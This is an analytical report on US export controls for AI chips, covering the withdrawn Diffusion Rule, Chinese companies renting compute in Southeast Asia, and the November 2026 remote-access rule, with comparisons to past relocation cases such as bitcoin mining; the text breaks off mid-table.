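Rhodium Group called the rule highly interventionist and wrote that in some cases its ratios and caps "defy market logic". This problem was less serious for the industry as a whole because of where chips already were. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and more than 75% was in the favored countries, including the United States. If every company had matched those averages, the 50% and 25% limits would not have constrained any of them.

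Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably take the company over the 7% limit. An Oracle executive published several blog posts criticizing the policy.

Malaysia also stood to lose more than other countries. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis projection that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3,500 MW in 2027, with nearly half designed for advanced AI chips. If Malaysian sites held as many chips per megawatt as the Abilene site, the country's whole quota would fill about 40 MW. Chips for the rest would have had to belong to approved owners or come in small orders.

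CSIS also warned that the quota would shrink as chips improved. About 50,000 H100s correspond to 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The warning overstates the problem, because the smaller number of new chips would do the same amount of computing. A more serious problem is that a fixed quota becomes a smaller share of the world's AI computing power as that total grows. By the end of 2025, its share was only about a quarter of one percent.

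The rule divided the EU's single market by favoring ten of the 27 member states but not others, including Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. A company's access to chips would have depended on which member state it built in. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that a European Commission spokesperson welcomed the rule's withdrawal and said EU countries should be able to buy American AI chips without limits.

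The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD warned that countries facing quotas might turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signaled to 120 countries that they couldn't rely on the United States for the AI they wanted. The American quotas wouldn't have covered Chinese-made chips, just as a treaty's caps don't cover chips in a non-member country. Every country that switched suppliers would have added capacity that Washington couldn't count or inspect.

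CSIS judged that the Chinese company Huawei couldn't replace Nvidia in the short term, because it was one or two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing. It worried more that middle-group countries would gradually build their own mid-level AI industries and rely more on freely available models, many of them Chinese. Rhodium Group thought the American strategy depended on domestic orders keeping the Chinese manufacturer SMIC too busy for Huawei to export much. It noted reports that SMIC had doubled the share of its AI chips that were usable, from 20% to 40%, which made that assumption less safe over time.

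Some middle-group countries would have gained easier access to advanced chips. CSIS notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for every advanced chip. The rule would have let them place small orders without a license and given them a quota that the bureau intended to approve by default.

### Withdrawal, and what companies did

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would drop and replace the rule. It cited the burden on companies, harm to American innovation and friction with countries that the rule had placed in a "second-tier" position (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). The rule was not formally revoked for another year and a half. In early 2026 the department circulated and then withdrew a draft that, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, would have required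 the owners of very large foreign clusters to invest in American data centers too.

The Commerce Department formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through a new rule on remote access to chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the planned publication date as November 19, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the repeal covers both the country groups and the data center authorizations. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule states that the government never enforced the old one.

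So the quotas and ratios never stopped a shipment, and their effects on location have to be inferred from the rule's text. If the 473 MW Nusajaya site in Johor held as many chips per megawatt as Abilene, it would contain almost 590,000 H100-equivalents. Under the rule, a company without an authorization couldn't have filled it. A Malaysian company with a national authorization would have been limited to 270,000 at the end of 2026. An American company would have needed about 8.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide to keep the site within 7% of its total, far more than even Google owned at the end of 2025. The site could have gone ahead if several approved owners had divided it.

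No company appears to have announced that it moved, canceled or delayed a data center because of the rule. Oracle opposed the rule in blog posts, and CSIS forecast that Oracle would exceed the Malaysian limit, but neither shows that Oracle changed its plans. Companies also had little reason to act quickly. The compliance date was only four months after publication, a new president took office within the first week, and a data center takes about two years to build. Ordering chips early wouldn't have helped much either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had set the quota count to begin on January 1, 2025, about two weeks before it published the rule. Some companies may still have changed their plans that spring, since companies rarely disclose that they kept a site off a shortlist.

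## Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia, 2022 to 2026

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but other American chip controls have been in force since October 2022. These controls first restricted where chips could go, and a year later they also restricted which companies could buy them. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips that foreign companies owned in third countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. By 2026 they were renting roughly a million H100-equivalents.

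### From shipments to headquarters

According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022. That month the US government began requiring a license to ship advanced AI chips to China. The requirement depended on the destination, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still order the chips for a data center there. The company in the worked example avoided a host rule in the same way, by building abroad and keeping ownership.

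The United States closed this route on November 17, 2023. From then on, exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applied wherever the chips were going, so exporters needed a license to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia as well as to its parent in Beijing.

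The Diffusion Rule had absorbed this second test, so when the government dropped that rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. Some may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries over the next year because they thought it had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States. But the bureau also let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice.

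In January 2026 Washington relaxed its limits on selling AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider, case by case, applications to export chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips that China could make that year. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, exporters had to prove that the sales wouldn't leave American buyers short of chips, and Chinese customers had to adopt compliance procedures and submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips still couldn't be sold to China.

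### Why the controls missed rented chips

Suppose a Singaporean company buys Blackwell chips, installs them in Johor and rents them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The 2022 test doesn't apply because the chips go to Malaysia, and the 2023 test doesn't apply because the buyer is Singaporean. ByteDance's engineers use the chips over the internet, which American law didn't treat as an export. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) described such rentals as perfectly legal, even from data centers in the United States.

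Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly chose third countries because the US government has more power to gather intelligence within its own borders. He notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security could have restricted foreign rentals by attaching conditions to its export licenses, but had not done so. He suggests it may have held back because rentals let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies, and left the government with a threat it could use later.

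The House of Representatives twice passed bills to treat remote access as an export, and the first one stalled in the Senate. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad. The Chinese developer Moonshot had drawn attention to the practice with its Kimi K3 model. The US government began requiring licenses for large rentals only in November 2026, under a rule that the next section covers.

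Southeast Asia's data center industry was well suited to this kind of renting. Research by the French bank Natixis found that only 16% of the region's data centers were self-built, compared with 48% of capacity in the United States (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). The region's other data centers were colocation sites, where the building's owner rents out space and power for other companies' servers. Since a company other than the building's owner could already own the chips at such a site, a Chinese tenant didn't need an unusual arrangement to avoid owning them.

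### What ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent arranged

Some of the known deals are small. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tan cites. He points out that these are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s by the conversion CSIS used for the Diffusion Rule's quotas. Tencent also reportedly had a five-year lease on 100,000 chips from Oracle, but Oracle canceled it in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

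ByteDance probably rents more chips in Southeast Asia than any other Chinese company. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports that it is the largest tenant of both Bridge and DayOne, two Singapore-based operators that together have 35% of the capacity held by the region's ten largest operators. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. DayOne also runs the Nusajaya site in Johor. ByteDance has arranged a loan of almost $30 billion, reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia, and 15 Chinese banks pledged 64% of it.

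Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Alibaba and Moonshot rely more on overseas data centers than other Chinese developers do, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, whom Lin cites in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Moonshot's use may not all have been ordinary renting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

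ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to buy chips to use in the region. According to a House disclosure in November 2026, they applied for licenses to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned every application without acting on it. The headquarters test therefore stopped a purchase that, according to ChinaTalk, would have added about as much computing power as China was already renting.

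### How much computing power China rents

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress published the estimate that most press accounts use. It covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud. According to ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, the institute's total for 2026 was 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies rented 1 million, or 22%. The institute expected them to be renting 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, or 32%. Renting would supply more than two-fifths of that growth. The forecast came out before the November rule, so it does not account for a restriction on renting.

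Other accounts of the study give slightly different figures. Garcia Herrero gives 23% for 2026. The Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* gives nearly a quarter and adds that smuggled chips supply a further fifth. Rounding could explain most of these differences.

These accounts give no error ranges, although rented capacity is very hard to measure because cloud companies seldom say who their customers are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has built two models, which the table compares with the institute's figures.

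| Estimate | China's total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Rented (millions) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 | Over 0.9 | More than a third |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 | About 1.2 | About a fifth |

The first rented figure and the last total are calculated from ChinaTalk's other numbers. All three estimates of the rented amount are around a million, and the shares differ mainly because the totals differ. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the April total was 1.8 to 4.8 million, and it describes its November figures as illustrative. Both organizations favor tighter limits on renting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no position on the policy.

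Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at known sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. A total near the bottom of King's range is therefore unlikely, unless many of the tenants turn out not to be Chinese. A forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests a larger figure. Before the November rule, the firm expected Chinese cloud companies' overseas leases to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. That would supply about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if all of it ran AI chips as densely packed as those at Abilene, but some of it probably runs ordinary cloud services or older chips.

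Estimates of Southeast Asia's share also differ. Garcia Herrero says, without naming a source, that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in the region. In Epoch AI's data, about 94% of the computing power at overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, and most of the rest is at Oracle's site on Batam. But Epoch AI mainly tracks very large sites, so it would miss many smaller rentals elsewhere. If two-thirds is right, Chinese companies rent about 330,000 H100-equivalents outside the region, and Tencent's Japanese deal accounts for about a tenth of them.

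Natixis estimates that 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, based on the owners and tenants it could identify. The share is more than 45% in Malaysia and Thailand but only about 15% in Singapore. For an upper bound, Natixis assumed every unidentified tenant was Chinese, which raises the figure for the four countries to 63%.

That assumption is extreme. If both figures cover the same capacity, about 31% has unknown tenants and 37% has no known link to China. Applying the known proportions to the unknown part would give a China-linked share of about 46%, although companies with something to hide may be overrepresented among the unknown tenants. The Natixis figures can't be converted into a number of AI chips. They cover all kinds of data centers, including those that run ordinary websites, and they count some sites as China-linked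 because of their owner. The Business Times notes that it is unclear what makes an owner China-linked.

### Other reasons to rent in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies might have used many of these data centers even if there had been no export controls. Renting is normal in the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic both do it. It spares a company the cost of buying chips, which matters to Chinese developers. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that they are short of capital as well as chips.

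The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* reports that land, electricity and fast-growing digital markets attract both American and Chinese companies to the region. By Tan's count, American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, although no export control keeps them from buying chips at home. Singapore's earlier pause on new data centers also pushed some construction across the strait to Johor.

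Cheap sites can explain why Chinese companies chose Johor over other places abroad, but they don't explain as well why the companies left China, where the shortage seems to be of chips. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a plan for a network that would use 80% Chinese-made chips, and warns that limited chip production could delay it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

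Demand from foreign customers is a more serious alternative explanation, especially for ByteDance, which needs computing power near TikTok's users. Caixin's *Chinese Companies Need a New Cloud Playbook for AI Abroad* (2026) reports that Chinese companies expanding overseas increasingly want computing power and local technical support for AI in their products. Chinese suppliers are following them. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. None of the estimates above separates chips that serve foreign users from chips that train models for the Chinese market.

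But training doesn't need to happen near customers, and at least some companies went abroad to train. According to Lin, someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, which found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could get only by renting or smuggling them.

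From 2026 onward, China's own restrictions also seem to have kept Chinese companies renting chips abroad. If American controls were the only reason for renting abroad, the January rule should have drawn some of the demand home, since a million H200s would have roughly matched everything Chinese companies were renting, but that doesn't seem to have happened. The Hindustan Times reported that Beijing had told technology companies to use more Chinese chips and by late November had in effect blocked H200 imports, with many of the chips said to be sitting in Hong Kong. The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) had reported in July that Beijing was allowing purchases to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training. Beijing may have approved only a few purchases or changed its mind. The Institute for Progress expects it to keep favoring domestic chips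 whatever Washington allows.

Some of the renting in 2026 may therefore be a response to Chinese policy. That policy can't explain INF Tech's Indonesian chips or Tencent's Japanese contract, because both predate the January rule and involve Blackwell chips, which the United States has never approved for sale to China.

After the United States restricted chip rentals, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia and was considering moving up to half of it. The companies would have had less reason to bring the spending home if cheap power or nearby customers had been the main attraction of renting abroad. However,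 this account is second-hand and dates from two weeks after the rule took effect, when none of the three had decided how much to move.

The applications for 1.12 million H200s help separate the effect of American controls on who owns chips from their effect on where the chips go. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted to own those chips, so the controls explain why they rented instead. But they wanted to put the chips in Southeast Asia, and Beijing's import policy, cheap sites or foreign customers could explain that choice as much as the American controls do.

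Economists often describe relocation with a leakage rate, which is the increase in an activity outside the area a limit covers divided by the reduction inside it. Here the increase is perhaps a million H100-equivalents, minus what Chinese companies would have rented abroad anyway. The reduction is the number of extra chips they would have installed in China without the controls. Nobody has measured the reduction, so the leakage rate is unknown.

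### Denying chips to one country and capping them everywhere

American controls deny the best chips to one group of countries and let most other buyers order as many as they can get. A cap would limit every member, including the countries whose companies now rent chips to China, and so would change the incentives of both tenants and owners.

Under the American controls, a Chinese company can't buy permission to own a Blackwell chip at any price, so it will accept a very expensive alternative. In the worked example, the company from A could install chips at home by paying the shadow price, and it moved to B only when that price exceeded $500 a year. A moderate cap would therefore push companies abroad much less than the controls do. A very tight cap could push them almost as strongly, because the shadow price could approach the whole profit from a chip.

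Today, a company that rents chips in Johor to ByteDance can buy more whenever it finds another tenant, as long as Nvidia can supply them, because the chips don't count against any allowance. Under a cap, each chip would count against the allowance of either Malaysia or the owner's country. Once that allowance was full, rents would rise to include the shadow price, and ByteDance could get more chips only by outbidding another tenant. Renting would then change who used the chips without raising the total in member countries. The world total could still rise if non-members added chips, as in the worked example.

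China would also have an allowance if it joined, and the treaty would need to specify whether rented chips count toward it. A user rule would count 4.6 million H100-equivalents toward China's allowance in 2026, according to the Institute for Progress's figures. A host rule or an owner rule would leave out rented chips and count about 3.6 million. The forecast for the end of 2027 is 8.8 million with rented chips and 6 million without. Inspectors would probably find fewer under any rule, because roughly a fifth of China's supply in 2026 was smuggled, and the holders of those chips would have reason to hide them.

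## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule is a US export regulation on AI chips in foreign data centers, in force since November 19, 2026. Its license requirements depend on a chip's user, location and owner, and it sets no cap for any country. Suppliers need a license if Chinese companies will use more than a small amount of a data center's computing power. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

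The rule aims to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The bureau issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The American law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the text. No amendment or license decision appears to have followed by December 3, when Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) described the rule in its original form.

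### The limit on Chinese users

A supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center outside the United States if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from a listed country. The list consists of Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. As in the 2023 headquarters test, a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is.

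The threshold is low. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed it. At the density of the Abilene site, 758 H100s would need about 0.6 MW, while the Nusajaya site in Johor has 473 MW. Even INF Tech's Indonesian deal, one of the smallest known, was about seven times the threshold if its 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s.

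The bureau adds up what all covered companies use at a data center, so ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit. It also adds up their use across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system. A digital connection is enough to link them. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's training job among several connected sites.

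Under the rule, a chip seller is expected to obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide these checks, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the limit also covers indirect use, such as when a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

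The limit still applies after delivery. If a data center in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents enough of them to Tencent, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorization. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

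Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until about February 17, 2027. The limits on new shipments already apply, though some news reports described the 90 days as a delay before the whole rule takes effect. The only grace period for shipments gives chips that were already on their way when the bureau published the rule 30 days to arrive.

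The only exemption from the limit on Chinese users is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The computing power must be used only for that purpose, and the arrangement must be reported to the bureau. ByteDance could use the exemption for the system that chooses videos for TikTok's users, but not for a chatbot or a video generator, because the exemption excludes systems that create new content.

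The bureau also says the 2023 headquarters test already restricts some rentals. That test covers advanced chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and the bureau now interprets those words to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data center operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, which fits the bureau's interpretation.

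The older test is stricter than the new one only at small sites. A data center with 1,000 H100s could rent 500 to Chinese companies under the older test and 757 under the new one. At a site with 100,000, the older test would allow 50,000 and the new one 757.

### Five countries, with an exemption for American owners

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. The bureau says these countries pose a higher risk of diversion to forbidden users, and it can add others. It set a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates. It will decide each application on its merits, considering national security and how well the country enforces export controls.

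Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). The bureau will therefore learn how many new chips American companies install in these countries. A treaty would need the same information whether it counted chips by host country or by owner.

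The exemption doesn't remove the limit on Chinese users. An American cloud company can send chips to its own site in Johor without a license, but it needs one if Chinese tenants there use more than 12 million TPP. The table shows how the requirements combine for a new shipment, assuming that any Chinese tenants exceed the threshold.

| Owner of the chips | Site | Tenants | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
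| American | Johor | American | No, if the supplier files reports |
| American | Johor | Chinese | Yes, because of the users |
| Malaysian | Johor | Malaysian | Yes, because of the location |
| Malaysian | Japan | Malaysian | No |
| Japanese | Japan | Chinese | Yes, because of the users |
| American | Texas | Chinese | No, because nobody exports the chips |

### How the rule changes the choice of site and owner

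In Malaysia and the other four countries, the rule gives American owners an advantage over other owners. The size of the advantage depends on how long licenses take and how often the bureau refuses them. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs about $4,400 per H100-equivalent, so a six-month wait might cost a Malaysian company $2,200. The worked example assumed that leasing from a foreign owner costs $600 a year, or $1,800 to $3,600 over a chip's life. If that figure is roughly right, a Malaysian company that expects to wait six months or more might do about as well by leasing from an American owner. If it expects a refusal, leasing may be its only way to get the chips in Malaysia.

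This would increase American ownership in Southeast Asia without necessarily reducing the number of chips there. The exemption covers recipients headquartered in the United States as well as those whose ultimate parent is there, so a company might even qualify by giving a subsidiary an American headquarters. The bureau may reject such arrangements, but it hasn't had to rule on one in public.

A Malaysian company that wants to keep ownership can build in a country where the location requirement doesn't apply, such as Japan. But the bureau can add countries to its list, so a company that left Malaysia for a neighbor with cheap power could need a license there too before its new site opened.

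Chinese tenants can't avoid the limit on users by moving from Johor to Japan, because it applies in both places. They can divide their work among unconnected data centers, each below the threshold, but the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad would need about 1,300 such data centers. Dividing the work might suit a company that runs finished models for customers in several countries, but not one training a large model, because its sites would have to be connected and would then count as one under the rule.

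Chinese companies could also rent foreign data centers that use Chinese-made chips, though these are scarce and the new rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Or they could keep renting from an owner that already has its chips and doesn't plan to buy more. That owner has less to lose if the bureau restricts its future purchases, but it still risks a penalty if the bureau's reading of the older control is correct.

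Operators that want to grow have a strong reason to house their customers separately. Suppose a Japanese operator has 100,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. It needs a license for every new chip it adds at that site or any linked one, even if the chip is for a Japanese hospital. If it puts the Chinese customer in an unlinked building, it can expand elsewhere without a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider such separation. The exemption for recommender systems is another reason to do this, because an operator can more easily show that chips serve only one purpose if those chips are in their own building.

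### Chinese tenants in American data centers

The rule does not cover chips rented inside the United States. According to the National Law Review, it regulates exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Texas has not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 100,000 chips in Texas without a license, while renting 1,000 of the same chips in Johor would require one. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* call this a loophole.

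In theory, this gives Chinese companies a strong incentive to rent computing capacity in the United States. Moving all the capacity they rent abroad would require about 800 MW at Abilene's density, and at first most of that would have to come from data centers that already have power. But the same analysts doubt that American cloud companies will take the risk of serving Chinese companies, especially direct competitors. Oracle canceled its lease with Tencent before the rule existed.

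Chinese companies that avoided American sites for fear of US intelligence agencies may now accept that risk if they have no alternative. But American owners would be wary of depending on tenants that a new law could soon exclude. Capital Economics, a London research firm, expected Congress to include further limits on China's remote access in a defense bill due in December. So far there is no public evidence that Chinese demand has moved to American sites.

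### Can the bureau regulate computing services?

Lawyers disagree about how much of the rule the bureau has authority to impose. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to say its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as a response to what many saw as a gap in the bureau's authority. Congress has not passed the bill, so critics can ask why the bureau wanted a new law if it already had the power.

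The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. This argument is strongest for new shipments. Export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product, and a license for chips bound for a data center with Chinese tenants still regulates the chips. The argument is weaker when an operator finds a Chinese tenant for chips it already has, because no chips move and the bureau has to treat the change of use as a transfer.

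The rule's legal basis is probably weakest for rentals that began before it and continue unchanged. The data center's operator must get a license within 90 days or face future export restrictions, but WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition the license would lift. In practice, the bureau may not need such a prohibition to get operators to comply, since most want more American chips and depend on access to them.

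The bureau's reading of the 2023 control is also in dispute. Under that reading, some rentals that companies and analysts regarded as legal were already violations, and the bureau is asking those responsible to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past rentals "contestable". An operator planning a new site can't be sure which reading will prevail, so the safest choice is to do without Chinese tenants.

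### Reactions in the first weeks

Investors reacted quickly, and shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data center infrastructure, fell nearly 20% on November 17, according to Latiff and Kok in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. YTL Power, an Nvidia partner in Malaysia, fell nearly 10%, Alibaba 5% and Tencent 3%. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose 7%, which suggests that investors expected Chinese companies to buy more chips at home.

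Share prices fell less in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule* reports that the data center trusts DigiCore and Keppel DC fell about 2% and 1% that day. Singtel, a telecommunications company that says its AI chips serve only Singapore, rose 2.5%.

These companies' share prices don't measure the effect of the rule alone, because there was other bad news. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on November 12 in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, and investors were already expecting closer scrutiny of the region's data centers.

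A more direct effect may have come on November 26. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers, and that operators had no instructions on how to apply for licenses. YTL Power fell another 10.4% that day, while the overall Malaysian market rose. If the report is accurate, local operators lost their supply before the bureau had refused any applications, while American companies in Malaysia remained exempt.

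Lenders have also become more cautious, property consultant Samuel Tan said in an interview for *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), published on November 25. Tan said that money had not left Johor, but that projects with many Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply with the rule, could have trouble raising funds. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project predicted that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved electricity in advance, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese clients. The forecast comes from one anonymous person and assumes that no other customers would take the space.

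The Malaysian government chose to cooperate. On November 18 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers should comply with the rule and that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). On November 24 his ministry announced that it would advise operators not to host or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed, that the United States had just blacklisted (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Refusing might have brought penalties, because under the rule Washington could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

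Malaysia doesn't yet know how much of its capacity is at risk. Johari said around the same time that his ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia plans to make operators disclose the export-controlled chips they hold. But Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that a colocation operator may not know who ultimately uses the chips in its building. American licensing officers will have the same problem, and so would anyone enforcing a treaty rule based on who uses the chips.

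Singapore said only that it was studying the measure and talking to affected companies. China condemned the rule and promised to take "the necessary steps" to protect its interests.

Most analysts expected data centers in Malaysia to keep growing, with more American owners and customers. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), Kenanga Investment Bank forecast that demand would shift toward American customers and operators without links to China. It also thought Malaysia could attract American cloud companies that face restrictions on building at home. RHB Investment Bank expected chip orders for sites under construction, or close to it, to remain mostly unchanged for the next six to 12 months. An analyst at the brokerage CGS International, however, forecast slower AI investment into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while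 companies wait for clarity about licenses.

These are forecasts from the rule's first days, and share prices can't confirm them. Malaysia had 55 data centers operating in November and another 62 approved projects. If the forecasts of an American shift are right, American companies should take over or fill more of those projects during 2027, and the monthly reports to the bureau would show it first.

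## Three limits by location: bitcoin mining, Singapore's data centers and carbon emissions

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, Singapore's pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022 and the European Union's carbon price all limited activity within a territory, regardless of who owned it. A limit on chips by host country would do the same. The three policies also have longer records than the American chip rules. Much of China's mining moved abroad within months, while data center construction spread from Singapore to neighboring Johor over several years. European heavy industry mostly stayed, although many economists had expected some of it to leave.

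### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess the answer to a puzzle trillions of times a second and earn new bitcoins when a guess is right. The combined speed of all these machines is called the hashrate and is measured in exahashes, or billions of billions of guesses, per second (EH/s). In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining, saying the industry's energy use was incompatible with China's carbon targets, according to Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023).

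The best-known estimates of where miners operate come from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. Rauchs (2021) reported shares of mining by location before the ban. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the shares for August 2021, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2022) gives those for January 2022. The centre's *Change Log* lists no newer map.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
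|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
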